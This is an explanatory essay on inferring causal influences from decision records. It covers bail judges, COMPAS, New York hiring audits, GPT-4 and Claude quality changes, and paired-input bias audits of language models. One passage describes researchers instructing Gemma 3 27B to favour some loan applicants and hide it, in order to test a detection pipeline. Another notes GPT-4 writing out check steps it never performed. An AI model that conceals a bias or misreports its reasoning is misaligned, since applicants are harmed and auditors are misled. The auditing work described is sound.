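In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the near-random assignment of judges to measure a different kind of discrimination. They analysed 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which 268 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. Judges rotate through courtrooms and shifts, and most defendants appear soon after arrest, so neither side has much chance to pick a judge. Because judges can request particular shifts, the researchers compared only cases from the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year. Prosecutors and public defenders follow other schedules, so a judge's measured effect is unlikely to come from regularly working with the same ones.

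After this adjustment, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues wanted to know how much of the gap would remain between defendants who were alike in whether they would have missed a court date or been rearrested if released. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done.

A hypothetical Judge D shows how they solved it. Judge D hears 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants, and releases 820 of the first group and 740 of the second. Of those released, 100 white and 200 Black defendants go on to miss court or be rearrested. Suppose the analyst learns from another source that 20% of all white defendants and 40% of all Black defendants in this court would do one or the other if released. Then 800 of the white defendants were safe to release, and Judge D released 720 of them, or 90%. Of the Black defendants,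 600 were safe to release, and Judge D released 540, also 90%. Judge D also released half of the risky defendants in each group, so the 8-point gap in release rates comes entirely from the difference in risk.

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the 20% and 40%. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for all defendants, because each judge was randomly assigned a similar group. No New York judge released everybody, so Arnold and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's defendants against the share released, and extended the curve to 100%. Their most cautious extension put average risk at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. With those figures, 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap remained between defendants of equal risk. Two other ways of extending the curve left 5.4 points.

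The extension is the weakest part of the method, so the researchers calculated how wrong it would have to be for the remaining gap to vanish. If their estimate of the average risk of white defendants is right, the average for Black defendants would have to be 51.6%. The difference between the groups would then be 17 points, nearly twice the researchers' largest estimate.

The result does not show that race itself influenced the judges in the sense of premise 3, because Arnold and colleagues deliberately count indirect discrimination. If the police have arrested Black people more readily for the same conduct, a judge who looks only at criminal records will contribute to the gap, even though that judge might make the same ruling if only the defendant's race were different. In a separate analysis, the researchers found evidence both of racial bias and of judges acting on real differences in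 risk. This evidence comes closer to premise 3, but it relies on a model of how judges think, which random assignment does not supply.

### How strong a confounder would have to be

When there is no natural experiment, an analyst can still ask how much confounding it would take to explain a result away. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a measure called the E-value. It starts from the risk ratio, RR, which is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in the other, with the larger rate on top:

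E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the newer Israeli data, the grant rate fell from about 60% at the start of a session to about 30%. This is a risk ratio of 2, which gives an E-value of 2 + √2, or about 3.4. An unrecorded trait could explain the whole fall if it were 3.4 times as common among early prisoners as among late ones and also made a grant 3.4 times as likely. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

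The formula comes from a limit on how much bias a confounder can create. If the trait is *a* times as common in one group and multiplies the chance of a grant by *b*, it can produce a risk ratio of at most ab/(a + b − 1). Setting *a* and *b* equal gives the E-value. The limit is also useful when one of the two numbers is known. In the 2011 letter about the parole study, prisoners with lawyers succeeded 35% of the time and those without 15%, so *b* is about 2.3. For lawyers alone to produce a ratio of 2, they would have to be eight times as common among early prisoners as among late ones. For example, if every early prisoner and one in eight late prisoners had a lawyer, the grant rates would be 35% and 17.5%. The imbalance in the newer data was far smaller.

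VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. If the interval for the ratio ran from 1.4 to 2.9, the E-value for the lower end would be about 2.1, and a confounder of that strength could make the result compatible with no effect. A highly significant result can still have a low E-value. In one of their examples, the association between breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8.

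An E-value is easy to overinterpret. It depends on which variables the analyst has already adjusted for, since the hypothetical confounder must act in addition to those. It can also change with how the outcome is described. The same parole figures imply that refusals rose from 40% to 70%, a ratio of 1.75, which gives an E-value of 2.9 instead of 3.4.

The E-value also does not indicate how likely such a confounder is. The Pakistani estimate of 4.2 points on an acquittal rate of 53% gives a ratio of only about 1.08 and an E-value of about 1.4, which makes it look far more fragile than the parole result. But few things could vary with both the length of the fast and the strength of the cases, whereas strong cases could come first in a queue of prisoners for many reasons.

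The E-value also covers only confounding. VanderWeele and Ding warn that selection bias, measurement error and missing data need separate attention. A judge who postpones long cases until after lunch can create a steep decline without the kind of confounder the formula describes. Calculating an E-value for the original temperature study would not have exposed the error of matching a court in Virginia with the weather in Texas.

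## AI systems judged from their records: risk scores, hiring tools and drift

An outsider who has only an AI system's outputs faces much the same problem as the critics of the parole study. The records may show that risk scores differ by race, or that a chatbot's answers got worse one August, but they leave out much of what else differed or changed. Software should be easier to investigate than a parole board because its owner can inspect the code or run it again, but outsiders often can't do either.

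### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a commercial program that rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime on a scale from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them with court and jail records, and published its findings in 2016.

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years (805 of 1,795), but to only 23% of the white ones (349 of 1,488). ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants, to see whether a racial difference remained after adjusting for other traits:

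log odds of a medium or high score = −1.53 + 0.48 × Black + 0.27 × previous offences + terms for age, sex, other ethnic groups, type of charge and later reoffending

The coefficient for Black defendants is almost seven standard errors from zero. ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score applies only to men aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no previous offences and no later ones. For such a man, the model gives a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. If the same man has five previous offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, which makes a higher score 26% more likely if he is Black.

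In its main news story, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, age and gender. A regression can do that only if it includes every relevant variable and models each one's effect correctly. COMPAS uses 137 questionnaire items, and ProPublica had only a handful of them.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that a mistake about how COMPAS scores vary with age could have made them appear to depend on race. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than white ones, and COMPAS gives younger people higher scores. If a regression misdescribes how scores fall with age, part of the error will appear as an effect of race.

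They described the mistake as an assumption that scores fall with age in a straight line. ProPublica's published table instead sorts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), but bands can cause the same problem. Suppose a program does not use race and gives a high score to everyone under 30 and to nobody else. In the middle band, 500 of 1,000 Black defendants and 300 of 1,000 white defendants are under 30. A regression that treats everyone in the band as the same age will show that Black defendants are 20 percentage points more likely to get a high score, though all of that difference comes from age. The parole researchers at first had no data on lawyers, whereas ProPublica had data on age but used it too coarsely to rule out this explanation.

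### Reconstructing a secret formula

COMPAS doesn't give reasons for its scores. The nearest thing is the company's documentation, which gives the form of the equation but not the weights. For the violence score, it is:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Rudin and colleagues tested this using only the scores and some of the inputs. People whose first arrest is the current one and who have no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the equation is right, these people should form a straight lower edge on a plot of everyone's score against age. The actual edge was curved. For the general score, it fell by 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. On this estimate, age alone lowers the score by about 0.8 points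 between 25 and 45, a range that ProPublica's regression treated as a single age.

The researchers then subtracted the age curve from each score and trained several kinds of statistical model to predict the remainder, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 in a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 in the most accurate one. They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

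A small drop in prediction error when race is added to a model is weaker evidence than it seems that race has little effect on the scores. Suppose race is a yes-or-no variable that splits the sample in half and is unrelated to the other predictors. For it to lower the linear model's error from 0.572 to 0.562, the two groups' scores would have to differ by about 0.2 points, as much as a young defendant's score falls in about four years. That difference could move some people from a low score to a medium one.

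The age curve is also uncertain. The method assumes that at almost every age, someone in the data has the lowest possible value on every component of the score. Rudin and colleagues could check this for some components, but they had none of the 12 items on education and work. If hardly any 19-year-old has both a diploma and a steady job, the lower edge will be too high among the young, and it will look curved even if the formula is a straight line. Their curve for the violence score is steepest below age 22, where this problem would be worst. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypotheses.

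Their argument about error rates is stronger. They showed that a model using only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. The gap between 45% and 23% is real and matters to the people the program wrongly labelled as risky, but a program can produce a similar gap without any information about race.

The records therefore established premise 1 and left premise 3 open. The documented equation doesn't include race. If the documentation is right about that, changing only a defendant's recorded race would not change the score, and the gap comes from age, criminal record and questions such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. Such questions may be unfair in themselves, but that is a different complaint. The documentation may be wrong about race, however, as it seems to be about age.

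The company could settle this by publishing the formula or by letting outsiders score the same questionnaire twice with one answer changed. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who was refused parole and then found an error on his COMPAS form. Because the formula was secret, he couldn't show whether the error had affected his score without having the corrected form scored.

### Hiring tools and the impact ratio

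Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use software to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has examined the software for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, describes it as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. For each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and each combination of them, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

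impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

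The ratio can be unstable for small groups. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79 relative to white men. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules therefore allow auditors to leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

A larger sample doesn't turn the ratio into a measure of influence. The city's example uses data that a vendor has pooled from several employers, which the rules allow. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and it ignores group membership completely:

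| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants to employer P, where the tool selects 60% | 800 | 600 |
| Applicants to employer Q, where the tool selects 20% | 200 | 400 |
| Total selected | 520 | 440 |
| Selection rate | 52% | 44% |

The impact ratio for group Y is 0.85, about the same as in the city's example. But it arises only because more people in group Y applied to the employer that takes fewer applicants. No one's result would change if the tool had classified them in the other group.

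A tool can also mark a group down and still have an impact ratio of 1.00. Suppose group X is as before, but all 1,000 people in group Y apply to employer P, and the tool marks them down for their group membership, selecting 52% of them instead of 60%. The tool then selects 520 people from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.00, although it would have selected 80 more people from group Y if it had ignored group membership.

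Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 applicants in each group score above it, the ratio is again 1.00. But an employer who interviews only the top ten might find that all ten come from group X.

The audits also cover only race, ethnicity and sex. A tool that marked down applicants of a particular religion, as in the loan decisions described at the start, could have an impact ratio of 1.00 in every category the law requires.

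### What the published audits leave out

The published ratios are a selected sample. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the score and the interview equal weight doesn't have to publish anything, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. An employer who expects an embarrassing ratio also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

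Enforcement of the law, which has been in effect since July 2023, has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

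The agency has since become more aggressive generally. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The fines are modest for a large employer, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, but every day of use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000.

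Stricter enforcement would lead more employers to publish impact ratios on their websites. But to find out whether a tool responds to an applicant's race, someone would have to submit the same application with only the race changed, and the law doesn't require that.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Claims that a model has changed over time raise a similar problem, with the date as the suspected factor. In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March and June 2023. The results that first attracted attention came from asking each version whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

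The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. They then tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and reported the results in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. The March version almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". The apparent loss of ability was mostly a change in the default answer, because on a list of only primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, even if neither does any arithmetic.

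Chen and colleagues later used a balanced list of 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite. The 84.0% may not reflect real skill, because a rule that checks only the last digit, calling a number composite if it is even or ends in 5 and prime otherwise, would also score about 84%. Therule would get every prime right and about two-thirds of the composites, which were picked at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000.

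This would also explain why the March version did so badly on the other list of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts of this kind. Only about one composite in 20 in that range has no factor that small, so their list contained only composites that are unusually hard to recognise. Both tests can be accurate and still give opposite impressions of the same model.

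GPT-4's behaviour did change between March and June, however. The prompt asked it to reason step by step, but the June version gave only its answer, so the average response shrank from 638 characters to about four. When the researchers left the instruction out, the two versions' accuracy was much closer, at 59.6% and 51.0%. On another task, counting numbers with a certain property in a short interval, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the June version again left out its working. A user who relied on the old behaviour would have had worse results whether or not the model still had the underlying ability.

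In one response, the March version listed the possible factors of 19,997 and stated that none of them divided it, but showed no divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model had written out the steps of a check without carrying it out.

The critics settled this dispute by asking both versions new questions, which they could do because OpenAI had kept dated copies available. More analysis of the first 500 answers could not have settled it. No one could have tested the parole judges of 2011 in this way, by sending them a new set of prisoners with stronger cases at the end of the list. But OpenAI kept old copies available for only a few months, and the new questions did not show why the default answer had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected fine-tuning, the additional training that companies use to adjust a model's behaviour, but only OpenAI could check.

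### Faults that looked like a decline

Users had also complained in 2023 that GPT-4 was getting worse in everyday use. Narayanan and Kapoor noted the sceptics' plausible explanation that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more. Two years later, similar complaints about Anthropic's Claude turned out to have a technical cause.

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse or less consistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says these reports looked at first like normal variation. Anthropic eventually found three faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. In the worst hour,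 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected.

A fault like this is hard to detect from outside. Suppose 10% of answers are normally bad, and a fault doubles that to 20% for the 16% of requests it reaches. The overall rate of bad answers rises only from 10% to 11.6%. An outsider would need to grade about 5,900 answers from before the fault and 5,900 from during it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. An engineer who knows which requests the fault reached would need only about 200 answers to affected requests and 200 to unaffected ones. The record of which server handled each request, which only the company has, is as useful here as the column for lawyers was in the parole data.

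Even an outsider who had shown that answers were worse would not have known why. They might suspect that a company gives cheaper, worse answers when demand is high. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the company's report, Willison quotes its statement that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The company's engineers could trace the faults, repair them and see whether the problem went away. Users could see whether the problem went away, but not the tracing or the repairs, so they had to rely on the company's account of the cause.

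A second episode, in the spring of 2026, would have looked much the same from outside but had different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* concerns Claude Code, a programming tool, and traces a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable answers |
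| Error in software meant to clear old reasoning after a long pause | 26 March to 10 April | The model kept losing its earlier reasoning |
| Instruction to keep responses short | 16 to 20 April | Worse programming |

None of these changes altered the model itself, so a user who concluded that the model had deteriorated would have been wrong, even though its answers had become worse. In the first change, Anthropic deliberately traded quality for speed and explained this in the product at the time. A user who suspected such a trade-off would therefore have been partly right in 2026 but wrong in 2025.

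Because the changes reached different users at different times, together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. The company found the effect of the third change by removing lines from the model's instructions one at a time and repeating its tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. This is the kind of experiment that premise 3 calls for, and it isolated an effect that the record of complaints had not.

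The error in the second change resembles the parole case in reverse. A tool like Claude Code carries earlier text forward during a session, so that text can affect later responses. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for more than an hour, but it did so at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A plot of the quality of Claude's work over a session would have shown a decline after a long break. Here the break did cause the decline, but the proof came from the code.

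### Other people's requests

Server load can influence a language model's output even when nothing is broken. The same prompt often produces different answers, even if the operator has set the model to choose the most probable token every time instead of drawing one at random.

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained why (summarised in Zhang, 2025, *Notes & Learnings*). A common theory was that the processors in a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, and that adding numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. The second claim is true, because computers round as they go. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

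According to the finding Willison quotes, the main reason nearly all services give varying answers is the varying load on the server, not the unpredictable order of the processors. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the computer groups its additions, and so how it rounds. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens comes first. Every later token is then based on different text.

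Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a test in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. All 1,000 runs matched when the software grouped additions the same way regardless of batch size. Full consistency slowed the system by about a third. The test confirmed the suspected cause by changing only that cause, but it required control of the server.

Server load is therefore an influence in the sense of premise 3. Suppose a model scores approval and refusal of a loan application almost equally, and rounding leads to approval when the server is quiet in the morning and refusal when it is busy at noon. Across thousands of applications, there is no obvious reason for the rounding to favour refusals, so the average effect of load could be zero even though it decides some cases. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement about quality, since load can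 change which answer a user gets without making answers worse on average.

The model's stated reasoning could not report this influence, because the model's input contains nothing about other users' requests or the batch size. Premise 4 is therefore true however honest the reasoning is. Leaving out server load is not very misleading in itself, but the reasons given for a refusal may present the applicant's debts as decisive, and a reader would not learn that the case was so close that another user's request could have changed the result.

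Server load also complicates attempts to replay a decision. The method in the first section changes the text while keeping the random numbers fixed, but it reproduces a run exactly only if the arithmetic is also the same. An outsider who sends the same application to a commercial service twice and gets two different answers can't tell whether the cause was a random draw, server load or an unannounced update.

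## Changing one factor and running the system again

The most direct way to test premise 3 is to change the suspected factor, leave everything else alone and ask for the decision again. Nobody can do this with a parole board. Researchers have come close with employers, because employers first judge applicants on written applications, which researchers can make up.

### Matched job applications

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, it took about 10 résumés with white-sounding names to get one callback and about 15 with African-American-sounding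 names, or callback rates of roughly 10% and 6.7%.

Because the names were assigned at random, applicants with white names did not have better work histories on average, so premise 2 holds without any adjustment. The names must have changed some employers' decisions. Their effect depended on the rest of the résumé, since a better résumé raised callbacks more for white names than for African-American ones.

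An employer who received one résumé twice under two names would probably notice. Studies of this kind therefore compare average callback rates over many applications, and identifying which employers respond to names takes a very large number. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies, or about 770 each. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by an average of 2.1 percentage points. The gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between companies, so gaps from almost zero to about 4 points were within one standard deviation of the average. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%.

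The same experiment found a near-zero, non-significant average gap in contact rates between men and women, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between companies. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* reports that some companies were more likely to contact women and others men. An applicant's sex therefore influenced decisions at many of these companies.

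The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman published the best-known criticism of such experiments in 1993. They were writing about studies that sent pairs of actors to apply for jobs in person, and they objected partly that two actors never match in everything an interviewer might notice. Written applications avoid that problem, but Heckman and Siegelman's other objection, about what the employer assumes about the things an application leaves out, still applies.

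Suppose an employer wants to hire people whose ability is above a certain bar. The employer believes that applicants from groups X and Y with identical résumés have the same average ability, but that ability varies more in group X. The standard deviation is 2 points in group X and 1 point in group Y. If the résumé suggests an average ability one point below the bar, the employer would expect 31% of group X and 16% of group Y to clear it. If it suggests one point above the bar, the employer would expect 69% of group X and 84% of group Y to clear it. An employer who prefers the applicant more likely to clear the bar will therefore seem to favour group X in a study that uses weak résumés and group Y in a study that uses strong ones.

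Premise 3 still holds despite this criticism, because the name changes who gets the call in both studies. But the size and even the direction of the gap may depend on the résumés the researchers happened to write, and the gap alone isn't enough to conclude that an employer holds one group to a higher standard.

### Searching for influences automatically

An auditor can run a *paired-input test* on an AI system by submitting an application, changing one thing and submitting it again to the same model, which retains no memory of the first version. Two versions that receive different decisions form a *discordant pair*. The test compares each case only with itself, which largely removes the differences between applicants that make up most of the noise in a résumé study.

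Auditors still have to decide which factors to change. They usually test race and gender because they already suspect those matter, and may never think of testing an applicant's writing style. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan example appeared in the first section, automated the search for factors to test. Their software sorts the applications into 10 groups by similarity, takes three from each, and shows these 30 to OpenAI's o3 model. The model proposes factors that might sway a biased evaluator and gives instructions for adding each one to an application and for removing it.

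The o3 model receives the applications but not the decisions, so chance patterns in the decisions can't affect its list of factors. Such patterns may have affected the temperature study.

A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model, GPT-5.2, checks up to 100 pairs for each factor and rates each pair from 1 to 5 on how well it isolates the factor. A factor stays in the study only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5. This check removed 235 of 556 factors.

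The rejected factors show how hard it is to change only one thing in a résumé. GPT-4.1-mini lengthened résumés by adding new responsibilities and achievements, and shortened them by deleting real ones. When it varied the prestige of an applicant's school, it replaced a community college with Harvard, but also a two-year degree with a four-year one. It made an applicant older by adding decades of experience. But adding "(he/him)" after a name changed nothing else, and every pair passed. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand, and the scores were within one point of GPT-5.2's in 80% of cases. That is reasonable agreement, though a one-point difference can determine whether a pair passes.

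The model under test decides each version in the surviving pairs once. The pipeline also drops any factor that the model often cites as a reason, because the aim is to find hidden influences.

### Counting the flips

The pipeline uses McNemar's test, which ignores every pair that received the same decision twice. If *b* pairs flip in one direction and *c* flip in the other, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

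Arcuschin and colleagues report that, over 2,500 inputs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. They don't report how many decisions changed with the applicant's religion. In a hypothetical breakdown that fits their result, 224 applications succeed only with the minority religion, 131 only with the majority religion, and the other 2,145 get the same decision both times. The difference is 93 out of 2,500, or 3.7 points.

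If religion made no difference, each of the 355 discordant pairs would be equally likely to go either way. On average, about 178 would favour the minority religion, with a standard deviation of about 9.4. The observed 224 is almost five standard deviations above that. The statistic is 93²/355, or about 24.4, and chance would produce a value that large less than once in a million tests.

The pipeline tests so many factors that using the usual 5% significance level for each would be misleading. In Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions it tested 84, and about four of those would look significant by chance. The researchers therefore divide 5% by the number of factors (the Bonferroni correction), which gives a threshold of about 0.0006 for each.

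They also want to stop early when the answer is already clear, since every pair costs money. The pipeline begins with about 200 pairs and roughly doubles the number at each stage. But someone who checks a result repeatedly and stops as soon as it looks significant will find too many effects. The O'Brien–Fleming rule compensates by demanding much stronger evidence early on. If *t* is the share of the available inputs used so far, the threshold at that stage is:

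2 × [1 − Φ(z/√t)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the number of standard errors that the final threshold requires, which is 3.43 for 84 factors. The *p*-value must be below about one in a billion after 800 of 2,500 inputs, below about nine in a million after 1,490, and below 0.0006 at the end. The pipeline also abandons a factor if its simulated chance of reaching significance is less than 1%. Together these rules cut the cost by about a third.

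The religion test probably stopped early. The paper's results table marks it as having done so, and the published interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points is too wide for 2,500 inputs but about right for 1,490. With 1,490 inputs, 90 flips one way and 35 the other would give the same 3.7-point difference and almost the same statistic.

### Which applicants the models favoured

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, and found 52 effects. They ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. These are some examples:

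| Task | Model | Favoured version | Effect (points) | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female | 5.1 | 2.8 to 7.3 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Black | 5.1 | 0.8 to 9.3 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Speaks Spanish | 4.0 | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 2.7 to 9.3 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 0.4 to 7.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Fluent English | 4.8 | 1.8 to 7.8 |
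| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 1.4 to 7.3 |
| Loans | GPT-4.1 | Female | 1.7 | −0.9 to 4.2 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female | 6.0 | 2.3 to 9.8 |
| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Minority-sounding name | 5.8 | 2.4 to 9.2 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority. By contrast, the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment favoured applicants with white-sounding names. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

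The 52 effects represent fewer than 52 separate influences, because the pipeline often tested one factor in several forms. In hiring, it varied gender in six ways, including different pronouns and different first names. This overlap also helps check whether an effect comes from how the test cases were written. GPT-4.1-mini might tend to write the version with the factor slightly better than the version without it, which would create a spurious effect. But some tests treated being male as the added factor and others being female, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women in both.

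To test whether the pipeline can find a known influence, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and to hide it. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 influences planted this way and identified the right direction for all 34. However, the researchers had told the model to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other, so the test provides little evidence about whether the pipeline reliably finds effects of 3 points.

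The pipeline misses some influences. In five complete runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, it found an effect of gender every time and effects of fluent English and formal tone four times each, but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. An auditor therefore shouldn't conclude that a factor has no influence just because the pipeline didn't report one. When more than one run found an effect, its direction was always the same.

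### One edit, several signals

The test shows that the edit changed some decisions, but the auditor still has to work out which factor was responsible. A first name can suggest social class and age as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names, but they studied employers in Boston and Chicago, and a language model may draw different inferences.

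Even pairs that the researchers chose as examples can differ in more than one way. In their example of tone, Gemma 3 27B rejects a casually written request for a holiday loan and approves a formal one. But the casual applicant wants to relax and have a good time, while the formal applicant describes a much-needed holiday with family. Gemma may have responded to the formality, the mention of family or the stated need. Similarly, the example for Spanish adds experience translating documents as well as fluency in the language.

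The researchers examined the Spanish effect further by replacing Spanish with French, German or Mandarin in 200 applications for each of four models. Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5 points in all four. French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a clear one (5.5 points) only in Gemma 3 12B. Arcuschin and colleagues think this points to an ethnic or cultural association, since a general preference for multilingual applicants should have helped French speakers too. The pattern is suggestive, but none of these results would remain significant after the correction for multiple testing. The four models also didn't include QwQ-32B, the only model in which the main study found the effect.

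Karvonen and Marks faced the same problem with universities in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They removed identifying details from résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a nearby mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the Black institutions. As the researchers acknowledge, a university also signals prestige and academic focus. Morehouse is also a men's college, so naming it changes the applicant's apparent sex.

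The researchers responded by intervening inside the models. Using a separate set of invented cases, they measured the average difference in a model's internal activations between Black and white applicants. They treated that difference as a direction and shifted the activations for every résumé to the midpoint along it. If the preference for Howard and Morehouse had come from prestige, this should have made little difference, but most of the preference disappeared. That is good evidence that the models were responding to something closely related to race. The method can't fully separate race from class, because the direction came partly from names, which may also signal class. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial systems.

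The auditor can avoid the problem with premise 3 by claiming less. The test is enough to establish that adding this sentence about religion changes some decisions. To conclude that the model favours religious minorities, the auditor would also have to assume that the sentence conveys only religion and that the religions GPT-4.1-mini happened to write about are typical.

### Flips that cancel and flips by chance

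McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between the two directions of change. If an applicant's sex flips 200 decisions in favour of women and 200 in favour of men, the statistic is zero, even though sex decided 400 cases. In Kline and colleagues' average, companies that favoured men and companies that favoured women cancelled out in much the same way. A model could produce this result by favouring women for some jobs and men for others. The hiring test used only a software engineering job, so it could not have revealed such a pattern.

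Random variation causes the opposite problem by producing flips unrelated to the factor. The researchers ran each version once, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. Suppose 710 of the 2,500 loan applications are so borderline that the model approves each one half the time, whatever the applicant's religion. Two runs would then disagree on about 355 applications, the same number as in the worked example, even though religion had no influence.

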